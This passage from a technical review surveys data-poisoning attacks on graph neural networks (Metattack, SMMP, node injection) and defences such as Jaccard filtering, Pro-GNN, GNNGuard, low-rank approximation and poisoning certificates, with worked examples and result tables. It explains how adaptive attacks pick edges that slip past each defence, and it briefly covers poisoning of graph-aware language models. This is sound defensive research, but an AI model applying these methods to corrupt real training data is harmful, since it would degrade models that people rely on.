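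$$p_{\mathrm{add}}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2+\delta},\qquad p_{\mathrm{delete}}=\frac{n_1-\delta}{n_1+n_2-\delta}.$$

For very small $\delta$, confidence falls at the rate $n_1/(n_1+n_2)^2$ for the addition and $n_2/(n_1+n_2)^2$ for the deletion. The gradient is therefore larger in magnitude for the addition whenever the right class has the majority. With four neighbours in the right class and one in the other, the rates are 0.16 and 0.04. Adding a whole edge lowers confidence from 0.80 to 0.67, while deleting one lowers it to 0.75.

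The gradient can overstate this advantage. With three neighbours against two, the rates are 0.12 for insertion and 0.08 for deletion, but adding or deleting a whole edge lowers confidence from 0.60 to 0.50. The preference for insertions therefore comes partly from treating edges as continuous.

The same arithmetic explains why nodes with few neighbours are easier to harm. Adding one hostile neighbour halves the confidence of a node with one friendly neighbour, but reduces it by only a tenth for a node with nine. Features also matter, because averaging in a very different vector changes a node's representation more than averaging in a similar one. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues this formally for new neighbours of equal degree. *Sparse but Strong* (2023) reports that the relaxed attack tended to connect nodes with very different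 features on Citeseer.

Dissimilarity alone does not make an edge destructive. DICE also connects nodes from different classes, using all the true labels, yet it lowered GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML by only 1.4 percentage points. The pattern also does not appear in every graph. *Towards Robust Graph Structural Learning Beyond Homophily via Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (2024) found that raw feature similarity did not separate malicious edges from genuine ones in Chameleon, a network where linked nodes often belong to different classes.

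A poisoner can also avoid the pattern at some cost. Liu and colleagues added a term to the attack loss that limits the fall in homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. On Cora, the unrestricted attack lowered homophily from 0.744 to 0.702 and GCN's accuracy from 81.7% to 68.7%. Under the tightest limit, homophily was 0.727 and accuracy 72.9%, so the poisoner kept about two thirds of the damage with 40% of the change in homophily. (The unrestricted figure is slightly too low for the stated 5% budget. Even if every edit had joined different classes, homophily would have been $0.744/1.05\approx0.709$.)

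### How the surrogate's training affects the poison

The meta-gradient depends on how the poisoner trains the surrogate, but the number of training steps has no consistent effect on the attack's strength. Zügner and Günnemann repeated Meta-Self with 10 steps instead of 100. At the 5% budget, the shorter training strengthened the attack on Cora-ML, reducing GCN's accuracy to 70.3% instead of 75.5%. It weakened the attack on Citeseer, where accuracy was 70.1% instead of 65.4%, and on PolBlogs, where it was 82.6% instead of 77.5%.

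In the one-weight model above, a single training step captures only half of the poison's eventual effect on the weight. This would not matter if every edit's effect shrank by the same factor, because the poisoner only needs to rank the edits. In a real surrogate, some weights settle sooner than others, so short training probably favours edits whose effects appear early. Early stopping should favour the same edits.

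Zügner and Günnemann do not report testing weight decay, the usual $L_2$ penalty on a model's weights, or early stopping. In the one-weight model, adding the penalty $\tfrac12w^2$ makes the trained weight approach $a/2$ instead of $a$, which halves the effect of any change in $a$. Weight decay could therefore change which edits look best if it restrains some weights more than others, but how much this matters on real graphs is unknown.

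The choice of optimiser and starting weights also affects the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues observed that Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, can weaken Metattack, while plain gradient descent can strengthen it. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) shows that two edges can swap ranks when the surrogate starts from different random weights. Its method, AtkSE, averages gradients over several starts or carries over some of the gradient from earlier edits.

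A further bias comes from the labels. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) traces the uneven spread of Metattack's edits to the surrogate's training loss, which covers only the labelled nodes. Meta-Self does not remove this bias, because it uses the predicted labels only after training.

### Stronger attacks since 2019

An attack that uses cross-entropy as its loss wastes part of its budget on nodes that the network already misclassifies. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the probability $p$ of the right class is $-1/p$, so a node at 1% confidence has fifty times as much weight in the gradient as one at 50%. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023) proposes GraD, an attack loss that gives all nodes equal importance. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, GraD is the average of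 $p$ over the nodes.

Liu and colleagues then changed the surrogate. Message passing makes connected nodes more alike, which blurs the feature differences the poisoner wants to exploit. Their surrogate, SMMP, passes the raw features forward alongside the averaged ones. They compared the attacks at a 5% budget with 10% of the nodes labelled. The table gives GCN's accuracy as a percentage.

| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
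|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 84.0 | 69.9 |
| Random edits | 81.2 | 82.8 | 67.8 |
| Meta-Self | 75.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 |
| AtkSE | 73.7 | 74.0 | 59.5 |
| GraD | 71.4 | 75.0 | 55.8 |
| SMMP | 68.7 | 68.2 | 55.7 |

Meta-Self's result on Cora-ML roughly reproduces the 75.5% accuracy that Zügner and Günnemann reported. But with the same budget of 399 edits, SMMP lowers accuracy on that graph by 15.8 points, twice as much as Meta-Self. The better surrogate barely improves GraD on Citeseer, however, and Liu and colleagues were testing their own method.

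Research in 2025 and 2026 has applied these poisons to models that combine graphs with language models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) poisons graphs with Metattack and with Nettack, an older attack on single nodes, then retrains the component that turns graph data into input for the language model. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) also concentrates on edge edits, on the grounds that they have proved more effective than changes to node features. That choice is consistent with an early result from Zügner and Günnemann. When Meta-Self used a 10% budget on Citeseer's edges and features together, GCN scored 62.8%, slightly higher than the 61.4% after edge edits alone. SMMP and Meta-PGD are stronger attacks than Metattack at the same budget, so they would test a new model more severely.

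## Defending models trained on poisoned graphs

An attacker who adds edges to a citation network usually links papers on different topics. The trainer can therefore compare the features of linked papers and remove, or give less weight to, links between papers with little in common. Other defences modify the structure of the graph without comparing features, or change how a node combines the messages from its neighbours.

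### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) began with one paper in the Cora-ML citation graph that Nettack had caused a GCN to misclassify with 99.8% confidence. When they let the network learn a weight for every edge and changed nothing else, it classified the paper correctly with 91.2% confidence.

Their defence, GCN-Jaccard, is simpler and deletes suspicious edges before training. Cora-ML describes each paper by the words it contains. For papers $u$ and $v$, let $M_{11}$ be the number of words in both, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ the numbers found only in $u$ and only in $v$. The Jaccard similarity is

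$$J_{uv}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{11}+M_{10}+M_{01}} .$$

The trainer deletes every edge with $J_{uv}\le\varepsilon$ and trains an ordinary GCN on what remains.

Suppose paper A has three words and is linked to papers B, C and D, which have three words each. The link to B is genuine, and the poisoner added the links to C and D.

| Neighbour of A | Words shared | Jaccard | Cosine similarity | Squared difference |
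|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (genuine) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 |
| C (added) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| D (added) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 4 |

With $\varepsilon=0$, the trainer deletes the link to C but keeps the one to D. A threshold of 0.2 would remove both links, but genuine links often have low scores. Wu and colleagues describe nodes 200 and 1582 of Cora-ML as similar, although their Jaccard similarity is only 0.113, about the same as two 20-word abstracts with four words in common.

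Node 200 originally had three neighbours. Nettack deleted its link to node 1582 and added links to two papers that shared no words with it. The filter removes both added links but cannot restore the deleted one, so node 200 ends up with at most two neighbours.

### Learning a cleaner graph

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, developed the idea of learned edge weights into a defence called Pro-GNN. The trainer learns a new adjacency matrix $S$, with entries between 0 and 1, while training the network. Besides the classification loss, the trainer minimises

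$$\lVert A-S\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert S\rVert_1+\beta\lVert S\rVert_*+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term keeps $S$ close to the released graph, and the second keeps most entries at zero. The third is the sum of the singular values of $S$, which is low when a few broad patterns, such as communities, account for most of the links. The last term penalises links between nodes with different features. (In practice, Jin and colleagues also scale the features by node degree.)

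Without the low-rank term and the classification loss, the trainer could choose each entry separately. For an existing edge whose endpoints have a squared feature difference of $d$, the best value is $1-\alpha/2-\lambda d/4$, or zero if that is negative. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.6$, A's link to B gets a weight of 0.6, the link to D gets 0.3 and the link to C gets 0. Pro-GNN therefore weakens the link to D, which GCN-Jaccard leaves at full strength, but it also weakens the genuine link to B. For a missing edge, the best value is always zero, so only the low-rank term or the classification loss can restore an edge that the poisoner deleted.

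Jin and colleagues justify the low-rank term with an experiment on Metattack. The attack quickly increased the rank of the adjacency matrix, and removing the poisoned edges reduced the rank faster than removing normal ones.

### Weighting messages by similarity

*GNNGuard* (2020) reweights the messages in every layer of the network without changing the released graph. The first layer compares the original features, and later layers compare the vectors the network has computed so far.

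Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the published code as first weighting each edge by the cosine similarity of its endpoints and setting any weight below 0.1 to zero. The network then divides the remaining weights by their sum, gives the node itself a weight of $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of remaining neighbours, and takes the exponential of every nonzero weight. It also carries over part of the previous layer's weights to smooth the result.

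For paper A, the first steps give B a weight of 0.67, C zero, and D and A itself 0.33 each. The exponentials are 1.95 for B and 1.40 each for D and A. If all the nodes have similar degrees, B then supplies 41% of A's new vector, and D and A supply 29% each. Without the defence, each of the four papers would supply 25%, so GNNGuard removes C's influence but increases D's.

### Low-rank approximation

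Entezari and colleagues noticed that Nettack mainly changes the small singular values of the adjacency matrix. Their defense, GCN-SVD, therefore keeps only the $r$ largest singular values and trains on the resulting matrix, $A_r=U_r\Sigma_rV_r^\top$. It does not use node features.

For example, a graph with two groups of three nodes, in which every node is linked to itself and to the other members of its group, has an adjacency matrix of rank 2. If the poisoner links one node in the first group to one in the second, the rank rises to 4. The best rank-2 approximation reduces the new link's weight from 1 to 0.56 and keeps the links between different members of a group between 0.97 and 1. It also adds links of weight 0.21 between each of the two poisoned nodes and the other two members of the opposite group.

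GCN-SVD's low-rank approximation weakens isolated, unusual edges but also loses a little detail in the rest of the graph. *DefenseVGAE* (2020) reports that GCN-SVD does not always perform well on clean data. The approximation would also preserve an added edge that fits one of the graph's dominant patterns.

### Robust aggregation

A GCN takes a weighted average of the vectors of each node's neighbours, and one extreme neighbour can shift that average a long way. A medoid is the member of a set with the smallest total distance to the other members, so a few outliers have little effect on it. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) replaces the average with the soft medoid, a differentiable version of the medoid.

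The soft median, from *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), is similar but takes less computation. The network finds the median of each feature over the neighbours, then takes a weighted average in which neighbour $v$, at distance $c_v$ from that median, has a weight proportional to $\exp(-c_v/(T\sqrt d))$. Here $d$ is the number of features and $T$ sets how sharply the weight falls with distance. If four neighbours have one feature each, with values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 10, their average is 3.25, their median is 1.05, and their soft median with $T=1$ is 1.00.

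Both methods have a breakdown point of about 0.5, the highest possible, so a poisoner must control about half of the inputs to move the result arbitrarily far. This guarantee is weak for papers with few neighbours. A paper with one genuine neighbour has two clean inputs, counting its own vector, so two added edges are enough to reach the breakdown point. Smaller shifts can also change a prediction, and the breakdown point does not usefully limit them.

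### Graphs whose linked nodes normally differ

In the versions of the datasets that Mujkanovic and colleagues used, 80.4% of the edges in Cora-ML and 73.6% of those in Citeseer join papers in the same class. Even in these graphs, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the genuine edges cross class boundaries, as do most of the edges that Metattack inserts.

Molecules violate the assumption much more severely. If an atom's only feature is its type, the Jaccard similarity of two atoms is 1 when they are the same element and 0 otherwise. GCN-Jaccard would delete both bonds in water and every bond in ethanol except the one between the two carbon atoms. The feature term in Pro-GNN would penalise the same bonds. Networks such as PolBlogs have no node features to compare.

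### Poison in the features

Jin and colleagues assume that the poisoner changes only edges. If the poisoner can also change features, a defence that relies on them may do harm. In the example above, adding one of A's words to C raises the Jaccard similarity of A and C from 0 to 1/6, enough for the link between them to pass the filter at $\varepsilon=0$. If the poisoner replaced the two words in B that also appear in A with words that A lacks, the trainer would delete the genuine link between A and B.

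Six of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues studied were not designed for poisoned features. The exception, GCN-SVD, can apply the same approximation to the feature matrix as to the adjacency matrix. In their preliminary tests, it was not considerably more robust than an undefended GCN, even when the feature changes were not tailored to the defence.

### Testing defences against poisoners who know them

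If a defence filters edges by a fixed rule, a poisoner who knows the rule can choose edges that pass it. Mujkanovic and colleagues classified 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that specific defence. Before running any experiments, they chose seven, usually the most cited in each category. Five were GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard and a soft-median network. The other two were RGCN, which represents nodes by probability distributions and gives less weight to uncertain features, and GRAND, which randomly hides the features of some nodes during training and penalises inconsistent predictions.

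"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" tested seven defences on Cora-ML and Citeseer, using five random splits of the nodes into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. The attacks took place before or after training and targeted either the whole test set or single nodes. For poisoning attacks on the whole test set, the study tried Metattack, Meta-PGD and edge changes transferred from attacks on a trained model, then kept whichever did the most damage for each number of edge changes allowed. Both the defences and the undefended GCN were tuned to resist attack, so poor settings did not put the defences at a disadvantage.

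Each attack needed its own adjustments. GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to break, because the poisoner only has to choose pairs of papers that share a word. Pro-GNN was harder because changes made against one trained model often worked only if the trainer used the same random starting weights, so the team attacked several models at once. They also left the low-rank term, which is slow to compute, out of the attack and started the search from a poison that worked well against a GCN. The final tests always used the complete defence.

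GCN-SVD took about three days. Gradients through the low-rank approximation are unstable, so the team estimated directly how much of each edge change would survive it. If $v_1,\dots,v_r$ are the eigenvectors that the approximation keeps, let $P=\sum_k v_kv_k^\top$. They multiplied the gradient for a change to edge $(i,j)$ by

$$W_{ij}=\frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2},$$

which is high when the kept eigenvectors already represent the two nodes well. These tend to be nodes with many neighbours, and the strongest attacks on GCN-SVD did connect such nodes.

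### What the adaptive attacks achieved

Mujkanovic and colleagues compared defences across attack budgets by plotting accuracy against the share of edges changed and measuring the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. Once the curve falls below that level, the trainer would get better accuracy by ignoring the edges.

For attacks on single nodes, they measured the area under the whole curve instead. Adaptive attacks reduced this area by an average of 40% compared with attacks made for an ordinary GCN, and the reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases. If accuracy fell in a straight line, a 40% reduction could mean that the poisoner needs to change 6% of the edges to make the graph useless, instead of 10%. It does not mean that accuracy fell by 40 percentage points.

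Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. GCN-SVD's accuracy on Cora-ML was below 24% when the attacker had changed only 2% of the edges, or about 100. GRAND and the soft-median network kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their designers had claimed. GRAND worked better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML.

The strongest attacks adapted to each defence's rule. Attacks on GNNGuard connected nodes with very similar features. Attacks on GCN-Jaccard connected pairs of nodes that shared some words, but these pairs belonged to the same class no more often than the pairs chosen against a plain GCN. Word overlap was therefore a poor way to detect links between different topics.

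The comparison may even make the defences look stronger than they are. An attack only gives an upper limit on robustness, and researchers have spent years refining attacks on GCN, whereas only one team had tried to break most of these defences. But the attacker in the study had full knowledge of the data, the model and the defence. Real attackers seldom do, so results against ordinary poisons are still some evidence of practical risk.

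An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters on larger graphs too. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a similarity filter on a citation network of about 169,000 papers. The filter helped against changes designed to attack an ordinary GCN, but was slightly worse than no defence against an attack adapted to the filter. They ran this test with only one random seed.

### Attacks and defences since 2022

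*GANI* (2022) attacks a graph by adding new nodes instead of rewiring existing ones. On Cora, its stronger variant lowered the accuracy of GCN-Jaccard from 83.55% to 75.46%, compared with 81.58% under Metattack. Adding nodes does not by itself explain the larger drop, because two other node-injection methods left accuracy at 81.52% and 82.69%.

Recent work on defences has mostly sought better ways to judge edges. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* compares linked papers using vectors that a language model computes from their text, and deletes links whose cosine similarity is below a threshold. The filter considerably improved accuracy on PubMed and Tape-arxiv23, another citation dataset, and in some cases the network was more accurate than one trained on the clean graph. Older defences gave inconsistent results across the same datasets. Comparing these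 vectors should identify related papers that use different words, which GCN-Jaccard cannot do. A poisoner with access to the language model could still look for papers on different topics whose vectors are similar enough to pass the threshold.

In *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, Lee and Park (2026) train a separate network to clean the graph in several steps before classification. They argue that adversarial training handles the trade-off between accuracy and robustness badly because one classifier has to provide both. Among the seven defences Mujkanovic and colleagues studied, the more accurate ones also tended to be more robust, but none used adversarial training.

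Some newer work tests defences against adaptive attacks. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) includes an attacker who knows every detail of the defence and chooses edges that will survive its cleaning step. This is a fairer test than Metattack alone, but its strength still depends on how hard the defence's designers try to break the defence.

### How GraphCloak fares against two defences

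Most graph defences were built for one large graph with labelled nodes. Liu and colleagues tested adversarial training and a soft-median network against GraphCloak's poisons on collections of graphs.

In tests on MUTAG, adversarial training perturbed either edges or node features, whichever the poison had altered. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean test molecules for models trained on clean data and on each poison, with and without this defence.

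| Network | Adversarial training | Clean data | EMinS | EMinF | SubInj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | no | 83.33 | 80.70 | 83.33 | 35.96 |
| GCN | yes | 86.84 | 68.42 | 78.95 | 34.21 |
| GIN | no | 87.72 | 74.56 | 85.09 | 35.96 |
| GIN | yes | 86.84 | 81.58 | 78.95 | 65.79 |
| GraphSAGE | no | 79.82 | 78.07 | 83.33 | 73.68 |
| GraphSAGE | yes | 34.21 | 71.05 | 55.26 | 57.89 |

Adversarial training lowered GCN's accuracy on all three poisons. For GIN, it restored about 30 of the 52 percentage points of accuracy lost to SubInj and about half of the smaller loss from EMinS. It ruined GraphSAGE even on clean data, so that network's results are weak evidence about the poisons.

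Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is not enough to remove the poison, but their evidence is thin. Every accuracy they report after adversarial training corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 38 test molecules, which suggests that each comes from a single run.

In general, adversarial training is also unlikely to help much here because, as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out, the trainer has only the poisoned graph to start from. The network therefore learns to give stable answers around the poisoned data, which could reinforce the poison's effect.

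For the second defence, Liu and colleagues replaced the usual aggregation with the soft median. The next table compares its accuracy with that of the ordinary GCN in their main experiments.

| Training data | ENZYMES: GCN | ENZYMES: soft median | IMDB-MULTI: GCN | IMDB-MULTI: soft median | PROTEINS: GCN | PROTEINS: soft median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 22.50 | 22.00 | 57.44 | 48.00 | 71.45 | 64.00 |
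| EMinS | 18.61 | 23.05 | 51.22 | 48.33 | 66.67 | 57.54 |
| EMinF | 20.56 | 27.50 | 42.89 | 47.11 | 68.91 | 72.07 |
| SubInj | 16.11 | 22.23 | 41.33 | 36.01 | 40.96 | 38.15 |

The soft median helps most consistently against EMinF, with gains of 3 to 7 points. On IMDB-MULTI, it restores about 4 of the 15 points lost. Against SubInj it helps only on ENZYMES, where the networks learn little even from clean data. (The improvements printed in the paper do not match these accuracies, and three of them are identical for IMDB-MULTI and PROTEINS.)

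A plausible reason the defence fails against SubInj is that the inserted nodes are densely linked to each other, so many of an inserted node's neighbours may belong to the same pattern. The median then reflects the pattern, and the genuine neighbours become the outliers. The defence also lowers performance on clean data by 7 to 9 points for the two datasets where the networks learn well.

### What a poisoning certificate guarantees

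Attacks can show that a defence fails, but surviving them does not prove that it works. A poisoning certificate is a proof that no poison of a given kind and size can change a particular prediction. For a test node $v$ that the network assigns to class $y$, the trainer has to show that

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\Big[f_y(v;\theta^*(\delta))-\max_{t\ne y}f_t(v;\theta^*(\delta))\Big]>0,$$

where $\Delta$ contains every permitted poison and $\theta^*(\delta)$ are the weights that training on the poisoned data would produce. If a certificate covers 60 of 100 correctly classified nodes and the best known attack changes 25 of the 100, the true number of safe nodes is between 60 and 75.

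This is another bi-level problem, and checking every poison by retraining is impossible. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, make it tractable with the neural tangent kernel, a description of how very wide networks train. For nodes $u$ and $v$, the kernel is

$$K(u,v)=\nabla_\theta f(u;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(v;\theta),$$

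which measures how much a training step on $u$ changes the prediction for $v$. In a sufficiently wide network, $K$ stays almost constant during training. The trained network then behaves like a much simpler model, such as a support vector machine, whose predictions are weighted sums of kernel values.

When a support vector machine has its best weights, each training example's weight is zero, at the upper limit, or in between with the example exactly on the margin. Yes-or-no variables can record which case holds for each example, so these conditions can replace the inner training problem. Gosch and colleagues use this replacement to turn the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers.

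Suppose a node's clean margin is 0.8. If the program proves that no permitted poison can push the margin below 0.1, the prediction is certified. If the program can only prove a lower bound of −0.2, the prediction stays uncertified, even though there may be no permitted poison that changes it.

The certificate covers changes to node features, including backdoors. It does not cover added or deleted edges, so it gives no guarantee against Metattack. It also assumes a sufficiently wide network, and a network of ordinary width may train differently. Computing the certificate can take very long as the number of training nodes grows. A certificate is also harder to obtain when the poisoner controls more nodes, and availability poisoning usually alters all the training examples. Finally, the certificate guarantees only that a prediction stays the same, so the prediction may still be wrong.

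*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) applies the same kernel to attacks that change labels. It is motivated partly by an earlier finding that one well-chosen wrong label could lower GCN's accuracy by more than 17% on a small version of Cora-ML. Changing labels leaves the features and edges alone, so the kernel stays fixed, and an exact certificate can determine whether a harmful set of label changes exists. The certificate does not apply to availability poisoning, which leaves the labels unchanged.
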